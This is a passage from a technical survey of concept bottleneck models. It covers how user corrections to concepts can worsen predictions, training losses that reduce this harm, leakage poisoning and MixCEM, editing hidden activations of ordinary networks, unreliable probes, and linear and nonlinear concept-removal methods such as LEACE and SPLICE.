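The model is right about all 100 photographs before any correction, 90 after a user corrects the wing colour, and all 100 after she also corrects the tail colour. If the encoder gets both colours wrong with probability $p$, accuracy falls from 1 to $1-p$ after the first correction and returns to 1 after the second.

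The prediction gets worse because the two errors had cancelled out and the user corrected only one of them. This happens even though the concept set is complete, no concept value carries extra information, and $f$ applies the right rule.

### When errors cancel

Whether a correction does harm in this example depends on how often the errors occur together. Let $a$ be the share of photographs in which both colours are wrong, $b_1$ the share in which only the wings are wrong, and $b_2$ the share in which only the tail is wrong. Before any correction, the prediction is wrong when exactly one colour is wrong, so the error rate is $b_1 + b_2$. After the user corrects the wings, it is wrong whenever the tail is wrong, so the error rate is $a + b_2$. The change is

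$$(a + b_2) - (b_1 + b_2) = a - b_1.$$

Correcting the wings therefore lowers accuracy if more than half of the wing errors occur with a tail error. If wing and tail errors are independent and each occurs 10 per cent of the time, $a$ is 0.01 and $b_1$ is 0.09, so the correction raises accuracy from 82 to 90 per cent. An encoder that infers every colour from the background tends to get the wings and tail wrong together, so correcting only the wings is more likely to lower accuracy.

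Errors in numerical concepts can cancel in the same way. Suppose severity is the sum of a bone-spur grade and a hardened-bone grade, and the X-ray shows only their combined brightness. For a knee with a spur of grade 2 and no hardened bone, the model may split the brightness evenly and estimate 1 for each. The predicted severity, 2, is correct. If a radiologist corrects only the spur grade, the prediction rises to 3.

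A true correction can make a model's prediction worse. It would never make the predictions of someone who reasoned perfectly worse on average, because she could always ignore it. In the bird example, she would notice that the encoder had labelled dark wings as pale, conclude that the photograph was a negative and reverse the tail colour too.

Overwriting a concept deletes its old value, and with it the evidence that the encoder made a mistake. The label predictor receives "dark, dark" for both a half-corrected negative and an ordinary photograph of a dark bird. More training wouldn't help $f$, because "same" is still the best prediction from those values. Propagation can help if the model has learned that the two errors occur together and can still compare the old value with the new one.

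### Measuring the harm

Verghese and colleagues define intervention harm by comparing the expected loss before and after a correction. With $z$ for the side channel, if the model has one, the expected loss after correcting the concepts in $S$ is

$$R_S = E\big[L\big(y, f(\hat c^{(S)}, z)\big)\big],$$

and the intervention harm is

$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing.$$

A positive value means that correcting those concepts makes predictions worse on average. This is called partial harm if some concepts remain uncorrected, and endpoint harm if all of them have been corrected. In the bird example, with the error rate as the loss, correcting only the wing colour has a partial harm of 0.1, while correcting both colours has an endpoint harm of 0. Partial harm matters more in practice, because few users will check every concept in a model that has dozens or hundreds.

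Since $\eta$ is an average, a safe correction can still spoil individual predictions. If correcting a concept fixes ten predictions out of 100 and spoils four, the harm is $-0.06$. Whether a correction is harmful can also depend on the loss. If a correction raises the probability of one bird's true species just enough to make it the top prediction, but greatly lowers the true species' probability for several birds the model still classifies correctly, accuracy rises while the cross-entropy gets worse.

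Koh and colleagues had already found in 2020 that correction slightly increased the error of a joint knee model. That model had a concept weight of $\lambda = 0.01$, compared with 1 for their main joint model.

A weight of 0.01 can be large enough on other datasets. Koh and colleagues chose the same value for their main joint model on the birds, where the losses have a different scale, because it gave the best species accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high. They conclude that concept and target accuracy aren't enough to predict how well corrections will work.

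A side channel can carry its own evidence about a named concept. Two suggested ways to prevent this are restricting the channel and training it against a second model that is trained to detect the named concepts in it.

### A side channel that depends on the old value

A side channel can also carry information that can be interpreted correctly only together with the encoder's mistake. Verghese and colleagues prove that correcting the mistake can then make the prediction much worse, even when the model very nearly meets sufficiency and localisation, the two conditions that Espinosa Zarlenga proposed for benign leakage.

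Their proof uses an abstract example, which is easier to follow with knees. Let $C$ be 1 if there is a bone spur and $U$ be 1 if there is fluid in the joint. Both are fair coin tosses, independent of each other. Only the spur is a named concept, and the fluid matters more:

$$Y = C + bU, \qquad b > 1.$$

The encoder's estimate $\hat C$ is wrong with probability $p$. The side channel doesn't store the fluid directly. It stores whether the fluid differs from the estimated spur:

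$$Z = \hat C \oplus U,$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. The label predictor recovers the fluid by comparing $Z$ with the spur value it receives:

$$f(c, z) = c + b\,(c \oplus z).$$

With $b = 3$, a knee with fluid but no spur has a true severity of 3. Suppose the encoder wrongly predicts a spur. Since the estimated spur and the fluid are both 1, the side channel is 0. The label predictor correctly infers that there is fluid and returns $1 + 3 = 4$, which is off by 1.

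Now the radiologist corrects the spur value to 0. The side channel is still 0, meaning "fluid and spur agree", so the label predictor computes the label as if there were no fluid. It returns 0, which is off by 3. The correction fixed a small error about the spur but created a larger one about the fluid.

The same thing happens whenever the encoder is wrong about the spur. The average squared error is $p$ before the correction and $b^2 p$ after it, so the harm is

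$$\eta = (b^2 - 1)\,p.$$

With $b = 3$ and $p = 0.1$, the error rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Localisation holds exactly in this example, but sufficiency falls short by $-p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$, which approaches zero as $p$ does. One can therefore choose $p$ small enough to come as close as desired to meeting both conditions, then choose $b$ large enough to make the harm as large as desired.

The harm is less dramatic when measured against the spread of the target. Raising $b$ also raises the variance of $Y$, which is $(1+b^2)/4$. Dividing the harm by this variance gives

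$$\frac{4p\,(b^2-1)}{b^2+1} < 4p.$$

If the encoder is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, the harm can't exceed 4 per cent of the target's variance, however large $b$ is. The theorem rules out a fixed limit in absolute units, but in this construction the harm relative to that variance still goes to zero as sufficiency becomes exact.

The bird example demonstrates partial harm more strongly. Its concepts are complete, so it needs no side channel and has none. Each colour estimate also contributes as much to the prediction as the true colour would. Both conditions therefore hold exactly, yet correcting one colour lowers accuracy by $p$.

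Verghese and colleagues explain the harm more generally, arguing that a correction can give $f$ a combination of inputs that never occurred in training. During training, the concept values and the side channel always come from the same image, but a correction changes only the concept values. Suppose a side-channel value is always above 5 when the encoder predicts a spur and below 5 when it doesn't. Removing the spur by hand could then give $f$ "no spur" together with a value of 8, and training did not determine what $f$ should output for that pair.

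This explanation doesn't fit the knee example from the proof. There, the spur value and the side channel are independent both before and after the correction, and all four combinations are equally common. Every combination appears in the training data for $f$, but after a correction some of them correspond to a different fluid value. Software that warned users about unusual combinations would miss the problem. Keeping the old estimate alongside the corrected one would solve it, because $f$ could use the old value to decode the fluid and the new value for the spur. In the worked case, $f$ would then return exactly 3.

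### Penalising harmful steps during training

The extra loss term $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ trains a model to predict well when every concept is set to its true value. It doesn't directly constrain predictions when only some concepts have been corrected. A model with 50 concepts has $2^{50}$ possible sets of corrected concepts, and this term evaluates only the full set.

Verghese and colleagues add a second term that compares consecutive steps in a sequence of corrections. They call it the monotonic intervention loss because it pushes the model towards a loss that never rises as the user corrects more concepts. If no possible next correction raises the loss at any step, no set of corrections can raise it.

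Each training step works as follows. The procedure draws a number of concepts between zero and one less than the total, puts the concepts in random order and corrects that many from the start of the list. It records the loss $\ell_S$ on each training example. Then it corrects the next concept $i$ and records the loss again. If the loss has risen, the increase is the penalty. If it has fallen or stayed the same, the penalty is zero:

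$$\mathcal L_{\text{mono}} = E\big[\max\big(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\big)\big].$$

For example, if a correction lowers the probability of the right species from 0.60 to 0.54, the cross-entropy rises from 0.511 to 0.616 and the penalty is the difference, about 0.105. A correction that raised the probability to 0.66 would bring no penalty or reward. The procedure calculates the penalty for each photograph before averaging, so a better prediction for one bird can't offset a worse prediction for another.

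Trying every pair of neighbouring sets would take too long, so the experiments sampled five pairs per batch. The penalty updates only the side channel and $f$. If it also updated the concept encoder, the model might avoid harmful steps by making its concept estimates less accurate.

The method can't always remove harm. In the bird example, $f$ receives the same list, "dark, dark", from both ordinary photographs of dark birds and half-corrected negatives. There is no side channel to adjust, so $f$ could reduce the penalty only by making less confident predictions for every such list, including those it already classifies correctly.

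### Results on synthetic data and birds

The first experiment used synthetic data with five named concepts and between two and 15 unnamed ones. Verghese and colleagues trained 10,500 models, varying the importance of the unnamed concepts, the correlations between concepts and the weights of the two extra loss terms. With only five named concepts, they could test all 32 sets of corrections and all 120 orders in which to make them.

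In models trained with neither term, 84 per cent of the orders were harmful. Adding $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ made the average endpoint harm negative, so correcting everything helped on average, but partial harm remained. Adding the monotonic term as well reduced the largest partial harm by up to 99.7 per cent. The monotonic term alone was less effective against endpoint harm. With moderate weights, the two terms changed target accuracy by at most 0.043 percentage points.

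When the unnamed concepts mattered more to the target, endpoint harm was larger and harmful orders were more common. But the size of the worst partial harm wasn't clearly related to how much those concepts mattered, so missing concepts can't be the only cause of partial harm. This fits the bird example, where no concept is missing.

For the second experiment, they drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from the 312 attributes in CUB and trained three models on each set: one with neither term, one with only $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ and one with both. The models used image features from CLIP and had a side channel of 32 unnamed values. On the test photographs, they corrected each model's concepts in the same 512 random orders and measured the loss as the cross-entropy of the species prediction.

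Without $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ or the monotonic term, correcting all 50 concepts made predictions worse, with a mean harm of 0.0198. With $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ alone, the mean harm was −0.0019, so predictions improved on average. Yet in 91.2 per cent of the correction orders, the average loss still rose above its uncorrected level at least once. Adding the monotonic term reduced this share to 51.4 per cent and the largest partial harm, averaged over the concept sets, from 0.0054 to 0.0004.

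The shares exaggerate the problem because an order counts as harmful if the average loss at any intermediate point exceeds its starting value by more than 0.00000001. The harm is small even at the worst points. An increase of 0.0054 in cross-entropy corresponds to lowering the probability of the right species from 50 to about 49.7 per cent. But these are averages over all the test photographs, so gains for some birds could offset larger losses for others.

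The benefit of the corrections was even smaller than the worst harm. Correcting 50 concepts gave a mean endpoint harm of −0.0019, which corresponds to raising the probability of the right species from 50 to about 50.1 per cent. A model that ignored its concepts and predicted everything through the side channel would have no intervention harm and no monotonic penalty. Low harm therefore matters little unless corrections also improve the prediction substantially.

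Both terms left species accuracy close to 78 per cent, but the concept estimates became slightly less accurate. Their mean squared error was 0.141 with neither term, 0.156 with $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ alone and 0.146 with both.

Label errors may partly explain why corrections made predictions worse on the bird photographs. This experiment used the original labels for each photograph, so some of the supposedly true corrections were false, as in the similar test by Shin and colleagues.

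All 80 concept sets also left out much of the information needed to identify the species. A simple classifier trained on the true values of each set was used to estimate the remaining uncertainty about the species, which ranged from 60 to 86 per cent of the original. Within that range, sets that left more uncertainty tended to produce more harm, though the association was modest. The experiment can't show how much harm to expect from a nearly complete set.

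Finally, the order of corrections was random in both training and testing, but a birdwatcher would probably start with the features she can see best. Verghese and colleagues suggest testing more realistic orders and focusing training on plausible combinations of concepts.

### Corrections on unfamiliar images

Corrections can also help less than expected when the image is unlike the training data. For example, an X-ray may be noisy but still clear enough for a radiologist to recognise a bone spur. Her correction matters most in such cases, but the model may be unable to make full use of it. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* by adding noise to test images and then correcting randomly chosen concepts.

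The problem arises in models that let extra information from the image bypass the named concepts. A concept embedding model computes its "present" and "absent" vectors from the image, and a correction only selects one of them. If the image is noisy, both vectors may be unlike any that $f$ received in training, and the inputs to $f$ remain distorted after the user has corrected every concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

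A plain bottleneck model with one probability per concept doesn't have this problem once every value is corrected, because $f$ then receives no information from the image.

With all concepts corrected, the plain model reached 89.3 per cent accuracy on both clean and noisy CIFAR-10 images. The concept embedding model reached 90.6 per cent on clean images but only 75.3 per cent on noisy ones.

Leakage poisoning can make corrections less helpful than they should be without causing intervention harm. On the noisy images, correcting the concepts more than doubled the concept embedding model's accuracy from 32.9 per cent, but the gain should have been larger.

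Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a standard for this called bounded intervenability. After a user corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that knows only those concepts. The concept embedding model fails this test on noisy CIFAR-10 images because its accuracy is below the 89.3 per cent that the plain model reaches from the concepts alone.

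A correction can make a model less accurate even if the model passes this test. In the example with wings and tails, the wing colour alone doesn't help decide whether the colours match, so the best possible classifier using only that colour would be right half the time. After the wing colour is corrected, the model is right 90 per cent of the time, far above that standard, but it was right every time before. Checking a model therefore requires comparing its accuracy after corrections with both its accuracy before them and the best accuracy possible from the corrected concepts alone.

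### Reducing the influence of unfamiliar images

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a model called MixCEM, which tries to use the extra information on familiar images and discard it on unfamiliar ones. For each concept, it learns two fixed vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", which are the same for every image. It then adds a part computed from the image, called the residual. The "present" vector is

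$$\mathbf v_i^{\text{present}} = \mathbf w_i^{\text{present}} + \big(1 - H(\hat p_i)\big)\,\mathbf r_i^{\text{present}}(x),$$

where $\mathbf w$ is the fixed vector, $\mathbf r$ the residual and $H(\hat p_i)$ the uncertainty of the concept estimate in bits. The "absent" vector has the same form.

The factor $1 - H(\hat p_i)$ reduces the residual when the concept estimate is uncertain. At a probability of 0.99, the uncertainty is 0.08 bits, so 92 per cent of the residual remains. At 0.9, 53 per cent remains, and at 0.5, none does. The researchers chose this rule because concept estimates on noisy images tended to be much less certain. After training, they also adjust the probabilities on a validation set, so that concepts given a 90 per cent probability are present closer to 90 per cent of the time.

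Training adds another term to the usual losses on the target and the concepts:

$$L_Y\big(y, f(\bar{\mathbf c})\big).$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf c}$ contains only the fixed vectors, selected according to the true concept labels. The term trains $f$ to predict as well as it can from the true concepts without information from the image, much as independent training does. It mattered a great deal for corrections, which still worked well when the researchers removed the ordinary concept loss, as long as they kept this term.

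The training procedure also sets residuals to zero at random, so that $f$ learns to predict without them. To make a prediction, the model repeats this random zeroing 50 times and averages the results.

On clean images, MixCEM was about as accurate as the concept embedding model. With 7 of the 28 attribute groups in CUB, MixCEM scored 74.5 per cent and the concept embedding model 74.4 per cent without corrections. With 9 of the 85 attributes in AwA2, they scored 88.7 and 90.1 per cent respectively. MixCEM's concept estimates were slightly less accurate on most datasets.

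The advantage appeared when the images were noisy and the researchers corrected the concepts. The table shows MixCEM's accuracy on AwA2 with the nine attributes.

| Test images | No concepts corrected | All nine corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.7% | 98.0% |
| Noisy | 16.7% | 83.7% |

On this test, the researchers report that MixCEM improved on the concept embedding model by up to about 48 per cent and on IntCEM by up to about 41 per cent. MixCEM also did better with blurred, shrunken or distorted images. Noise still greatly reduced accuracy before any corrections, and even with all nine concepts corrected, accuracy remained 14 points below the result on clean images. In most of the noise tests, MixCEM's accuracy stayed near or above what the corrected concepts alone could achieve. The exceptions were on CIFAR-10 and, briefly, CelebA, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute them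 to unreliable concept labels.

The gate depends on the encoder becoming uncertain when an image is unfamiliar, which doesn't always happen. The background-based encoder described earlier gives "black" a probability of 0.9 for every bird in a forest, including the white ones. The gate would let through 53 per cent of the residual whether the bird is black or white.

MixCEM nevertheless did well on TravelingBirds, where the backgrounds change after training. When the concept set was incomplete and every available concept was corrected, MixCEM was more than ten percentage points more accurate than IntCEM on the changed backgrounds. The fixed vectors may explain this better than the gate, since they can't carry information about the background. When the concept set was complete and no concepts were corrected, another model built on fixed vectors did better than MixCEM.

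The method also assumes that the user can still recognise the concept. If noise obscures the bone spur for both the radiologist and the encoder, she has no true value to enter. The gate then has to block the misleading information without her correction, and it will fail if the encoder assigns high confidence to its prediction about the spur.

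## Can a model trained without concepts be made to support intervention?

A hospital that already uses an ordinary X-ray classifier may not want to replace it with a concept bottleneck model, because training the replacement would require concept labels for the whole training set. The ordinary network has no value called "pneumonia" for a doctor to overwrite, but its hidden layers may still contain information about pneumonia. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) use that information to intervene on networks trained without concepts. Their method needs concept labels only for a small validation set.

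### Editing the hidden activations

The method splits the trained network at one of its hidden layers. The layers up to that point turn the features $x$ into a list of numbers $h$, the activations. The remaining layers $f$ turn the activations into the prediction, $\hat y = f(h)$.

An intervention has three steps. The first is to train a probe $q$, a small classifier that estimates the concepts from the activations, without changing the network. The second is to look for new activations $h'$ that are as close as possible to $h$ but make the probe report the values $c'$ that the user wants:

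$$\min_{h'} \; d(h, h') \quad \text{subject to} \quad q(h') = c'.$$

In the third step, $f$ computes a new prediction from $h'$.

The constraint is often impossible to meet exactly, because a probe that returns probabilities never quite reaches 0 or 1. Laguna and colleagues therefore minimise a weighted sum, starting from $h$ and following the gradient:

$$\min_{h'} \; \lambda\, L_C\big(q(h'), c'\big) + d(h, h').$$

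$\lambda$ sets how strongly the edit enforces the user's values. Suppose the probe's logit for "pneumonia" is −1, a probability of 27 per cent, and rises by 1 for each unit the activations move in the concept's direction. The user enters "present". With a cross-entropy loss and the squared distance, $\lambda = 4$ moves the logit to 0, which raises the probability to 50 per cent. Reaching 73 per cent requires a $\lambda$ of about 15. In a bottleneck model, by contrast, the user's value replaces the old one.

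A larger $\lambda$ made corrections more effective in the experiments, but it also moved the activations further from those $f$ received in training. In a two-dimensional projection of the synthetic data, the edited activations mostly stayed among the originals at $\lambda = 0.2$, but many lay outside them at 0.4, and the main experiments used 0.8.

The list $c'$ covers every concept. For concepts the user hasn't corrected, it contains the probe's own estimates, so the loss penalises any change to those estimates. The method therefore imitates overwriting and is not designed to propagate corrections to other concepts.

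### Measuring intervenability and training for it

Laguna and colleagues define intervenability as the expected fall in the target loss after an intervention:

$$E_{(x,c,y)}\, E_{c' \sim \pi}\Big[L_Y\big(f(h), y\big) - L_Y\big(f(h'), y\big)\Big].$$

The distribution $\pi$ describes which values the user enters, such as the true values of a random half of the concepts. For a bottleneck model, $f(\hat c)$ and $f(c')$ replace $f(h)$ and $f(h')$. If the user always corrects the same set of concepts under $\pi$, intervenability is the negative of that set's intervention harm. If correcting them lowers the average loss from 0.50 to 0.35, intervenability is 0.15 and harm is −0.15.

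A score near zero is hard to interpret on its own. The concepts may carry little information about the target, or the network may encode them without using them. The activations may also match the true concepts so closely that there is little to correct. Or the probe may be too inaccurate to find the right edit.

The measure can also serve as a training objective, but a model could raise it simply by making its uncorrected predictions worse. Laguna and colleagues therefore combine it with the ordinary target loss, which gives

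$$(1-\beta)\,L_Y\big(f(h), y\big) + \beta\, L_Y\big(f(h'), y\big).$$

The experiments set $\beta = 1$, so only the loss after the intervention counts. Each training step corrects a random half of the concepts and updates only $f$. Updating the earlier layers too would change the activations, so the probe would need refitting each time.

This fine-tuning trains $f$ to use the true concept values that the edit puts into the activations. A good result therefore shows that the remaining layers can learn to respond to corrections, but corrections no longer show what the original network relied on.

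### Synthetic data and chest X-rays

The synthetic dataset had 50,000 cases, each with 1,500 features and 30 yes-or-no concepts. In one version, the 30 concepts determined the target. Corrections improved the original network's predictions, but much less than they improved a bottleneck model's. Fine-tuning made corrections about as effective as they were in the bottleneck model. They still worked well when the labelled validation set was cut to 50 cases, 0.5 per cent of its original size.

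In the other version, the target also depended on 90 unlabelled concepts. The original network predicted better than the bottleneck model, and fine-tuning made corrections more effective while still predicting better than the bottleneck model. This is expected from editing activations instead of replacing them, because $h'$ can retain information about the unlabelled concepts.

The medical test used 54,276 chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection, one per patient. The target was whether the X-ray showed any finding, and the 13 concepts included pneumonia, fractures and fluid around the lungs. A program had extracted all the labels from radiologists' reports. Corrections helped the network only after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model outperformed the bottleneck model. Even without corrections, its AUC was 0.808, compared with 0.789 for the original network and 0.765 for the bottleneck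 model. A second X-ray collection, CheXpert, gave similar results.

The original network's failure is surprising because a doctor who confirms pneumonia has already established that there is a finding. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the network may not rely strongly on these concepts. The probe may also be partly responsible, since its average AUC for the concepts was only 0.743. The overlap between concepts and target also makes the fine-tuned model's task easier, because $f$ can learn that almost any concept marked "present" means "finding".

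Two further results limit the case for the method. On the CUB birds, the fine-tuned model performed visibly worse than the original network before any corrections. On the AwA2 animals, corrections raised the original network's AUC when Laguna and colleagues used Euclidean distance, but slightly lowered it when they measured distance by the angle between activation vectors. Fine-tuned models worked well with both distances.

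### Replacing the last layers with concepts

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model also starts from a trained network, but it discards the layers after $h$. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) represent each concept by a direction in the activations. To find it, they train a linear classifier on 50 pairs of images with and without the concept and take the vector $v_i$ perpendicular to its boundary. These images need not come from the network's training data. For everyday concepts, CLIP's text encoder can produce the vector from a word such as "stripes", without labelled images.

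The concept scores are then

$$s_i = \frac{h \cdot v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert^2},$$

and a sparse linear predictor computes the target from them. If the concepts are incomplete, a hybrid version adds a second linear predictor $r(h)$, which receives all the activations and learns to make up the difference. The table gives accuracy for the first three datasets and AUC for the two sets of skin images.

| Dataset | Original network | Post-hoc model | Hybrid |
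|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| CUB | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC (skin) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the post-hoc model as comparable to the original on every dataset except CIFAR-100. That description is generous for CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell by 11 points, and for ISIC. With concept vectors from CLIP, accuracy rose to 0.833 on CIFAR-10 and 0.600 on CIFAR-100.

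The hybrid recovers most of the lost accuracy through a side channel, $r(h)$, which it adds to the sparse predictor's output, $g(s)$. Correcting a concept changes $g(s)$ but not $r(h)$, so the hybrid's output moves by exactly as much as it would without $r(h)$. In the tests by Laguna and colleagues, the hybrid was accordingly a little more accurate than the plain post-hoc model but gained no more from corrections. Corrections made the plain post-hoc model worse on the synthetic data with unlabelled concepts, and they had little effect or did harm on the chest X-rays.

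Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed editing a rule the model has learned, rather than correcting its description of one case. If the predictor counts "snow" as evidence for "dog", a user can set that weight to zero and change the predictions for all images at once. The post-hoc stochastic models described earlier have a similar name but start from a network that already has a concept layer.

### When two concept directions overlap

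Suppose a probe scores "grey wings" along the direction $u = (1, 0)$ and "grey tail" along $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine is $u \cdot v = 0.6$. The smallest edit that raises the wing score by 1 is a step of length 1 along $u$. This step also raises the tail score by 0.6, even though the edit specified only the wing score.

To keep the tail score fixed, the edit $\delta$ must satisfy $u \cdot \delta = 1$ and $v \cdot \delta = 0$. The only solution is $\delta = (1, -0.75)$, whose length is $\sqrt{1 + 0.5625} = 1.25$. For any cosine $\rho$ the required length is

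$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},$$

which is 2.3 at a cosine of 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. The more the directions overlap, the further the activations must move to separate the concepts, and the less likely it is that $f$ has learned what to do with the result.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) treats the general case, looking for the smallest change that sets one concept score to zero and keeps all the others fixed. If the columns of $V$ are the concept vectors and $\Delta$ lists the desired changes in the scores, the smallest edit is

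$$\delta = V\,(V^\top V)^{-1} \Delta,$$

provided that no concept vector is a combination of the others.

After someone confirms grey wings, the tail estimate should move according to the correlation that remains between the two concepts once the features are known. Neither edit of the bird's activations propagates the confirmation properly in this sense. The short edit changes the tail according to the cosine, which depends only on the probe's weights. It would change the tail needlessly if the cosine were 0.6 and the remaining correlation were zero, and too little if the cosine were zero and the remaining correlation were strong.

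Measuring distance relative to the covariance $\Sigma$ of the activations doesn't solve this. The smallest edit then moves the tail score by

$$\frac{v^\top \Sigma\, u}{u^\top \Sigma\, u},$$

which is how much the tail score typically rises with the wing score from one image to another. That is a correlation before seeing the photograph, and using it counts the evidence twice, as in the earlier example with two readings.

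In post-hoc bottleneck models, the overlap instead affects the initial scores. An activation that points exactly along $u$ gets a tail score of 0.6. Overwriting the wing score leaves that tail score unchanged, because the user edits the scores and not the activations behind them.

### When the probe follows a different feature

This section has so far assumed that the probe finds the right direction for each concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that correlation can tilt that direction towards an unrelated feature, even when the concept's own feature is enough to predict the concept perfectly.

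For example, suppose the activations consist of a number $p$ that reflects the concept and a number $m$ that reflects something else the network uses to predict the target. The training data contain four kinds of case.

| Concept | $p$ | $m$ | Score from $p$ alone | Score $(p+m)/\sqrt2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Present | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Absent | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 |
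| Absent | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1.41 |

Both scores classify every case correctly, but training a probe to separate the two groups by the widest margin produces the second, because its closest cases are 1.41 from the boundary instead of 1. The correlated feature $m$ moves the two cases near the boundary farther from it. It points the wrong way for the other two, but they are far enough away that this doesn't reduce the margin. Kumar and colleagues prove that such a probe uses the other feature whenever that feature also separates the cases closest to the boundary. Their proof assumes training for the widest margin, which the usual logistic loss approaches after long enough training on separable data.

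A user sets the concept to "present" in the last case, $(-3, 1)$. The smallest edit that raises the probe's score from −1.41 to 1.41 adds $(2, 2)$, which gives $(-1, 3)$. The probe now classifies the concept as present, but $p$ is still negative, as it is in every case without the concept. The edit also triples $m$, which changes the prediction. Someone who saw the prediction change would conclude that the network uses the concept to predict the target, but it uses only $m$.

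### Removing a concept without removing what goes with it

Some users want a model to ignore a concept, such as gender in a program that screens job applications. A common approach, null-space projection, trains a probe for the concept, deletes the probe's direction from the activations and repeats this until no probe can predict the concept from them.

In the example above, the first deletion turns both $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ into $(0, 0)$, which erases $m$ in two of the four kinds of case. The other two become $(2, -2)$ and $(-2, 2)$, where $m = -p$. A final layer that used only $m$ ignored the concept before the deletion, but now its input depends on the concept.

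Kumar and colleagues tested this with text classifiers that they had trained not to use the concept, so a good removal method should not have changed the predictions. In one synthetic task, the classifier detected number words and the concept to be removed was sentence length. Repeated projection eventually reduced accuracy to chance, 50 per cent, and did so faster when sentence length and number words were more strongly correlated. Stopping early could leave the classifier more dependent on sentence length than it was before projection. At one level of correlation, when accuracy first began to drop, changing the sentence length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

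The same thing happened with real text. The task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation above zero. Training the network against a probe, the other common method at the time, reduced the influence of negation words but didn't eliminate it. This training made no significant difference on two sets of tweets.

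These results also undermine a popular test of whether a model uses a concept, which is to remove the concept and see whether accuracy drops. Here, accuracy dropped even for classifiers that didn't use the concept. Kumar and colleagues propose measuring a model's accuracy on the cases that break the usual correlation, then comparing it with the accuracy of a classifier known not to use the concept. If these accuracies are 60 and 80 per cent, the score is $|1 - 60/80| = 0.25$, where zero is best.

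Later methods calculate the projection directly from covariances instead of repeatedly training probes. LEACE, from 2023, finds the smallest change to the activations after which no linear classifier can predict the concept. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a condition that protects the task. Their method, SPLICE, looks for the least distorting projection $P$ with

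$$P\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, c) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, y) = \mathrm{Cov}(h, y).$$

For the two bird directions $u$ and $v$, suppose the activations are uncorrelated and each have variance 1, and that the target varies with them along $u$ and the unwanted concept along $v$. LEACE deletes the part along $v$, which turns $u$ into $(0.64, -0.48)$. If the final layer projects the activations onto $u$, its output keeps 64 per cent of its covariance with the target under LEACE and all of it under SPLICE.

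However, SPLICE doesn't recover any information. After either projection, only one number is left, the component of $h$ perpendicular to $v$. LEACE leaves this number as it is, and SPLICE multiplies it by 1.25 and writes it along $u$. Its correlation with the target is 80 per cent of the original in both cases. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if the final layer is refitted without regularisation, all projections that delete the same directions give the same predictions. The choice of projection matters when the final layer is frozen, as in most uses of large language models, or refitted with regularisation.

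Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove that a linear map that deletes one direction and preserves another must lengthen some activations by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two directions. This factor is again 1.25 at a cosine of 0.6. If the directions are the same or opposite, no linear map can delete one and preserve the other.

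Holstege and colleagues tested SPLICE on short biographies, where the task was to identify professors and the unwanted concept was gender. The more strongly gender correlated with being a professor in training, the more SPLICE outperformed LEACE on test data without that correlation. They then applied the projections to the last layer of Llama language models, without retraining, to remove stereotypes, such as expecting a plumber to be "he", and keep facts, such as a waitress being "she". The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" are multiplied when a profession's factual score rises by one.

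| Model | Original | After LEACE | After SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

For stereotypes, the same figure fell from between 3.6 and 4.0 to between 0.8 and 0.9 with both methods, where 1 means no influence. SPLICE clearly kept more of the factual signal than LEACE, but it also changed that signal, which grew by more than half in the two Llama 2 models and shrank by almost a third in Llama 3. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers.

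After a linear method removes a concept, a more flexible classifier may still be able to find it. Two methods address this while trying to protect correlated information. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) describes a method that alternates between removing the concept and making information about the task easier to access, without letting the concept become more visible again. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) estimate the region that activations from natural inputs occupy and keep each removal step within it. They report the best results so far for nonlinear removal across 119 settings with text and images.

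Keeping edits within the natural region avoids giving $f$ activations unlike any it has learned to handle, which can happen when $\lambda$ is large. But edits restricted this way can't separate concepts that always occur together. If every natural photograph of grey wings also shows a grey tail, no point in the region represents grey wings without a grey tail.

Suppressing a feature can also easily be mistaken for removing it. Samanta and colleagues trained small networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, with two of the features represented in opposite directions. They then trained only the output layer to stop reconstructing one of these two. The output for that feature fell almost to zero, and its AUC for detecting the feature was 0.505, about chance. Restoring a single number in the output layer, the feature's bias, brought the AUC back to 0.815, so the feature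 had still been present in the activations.

### Deleting or replacing a concept in text

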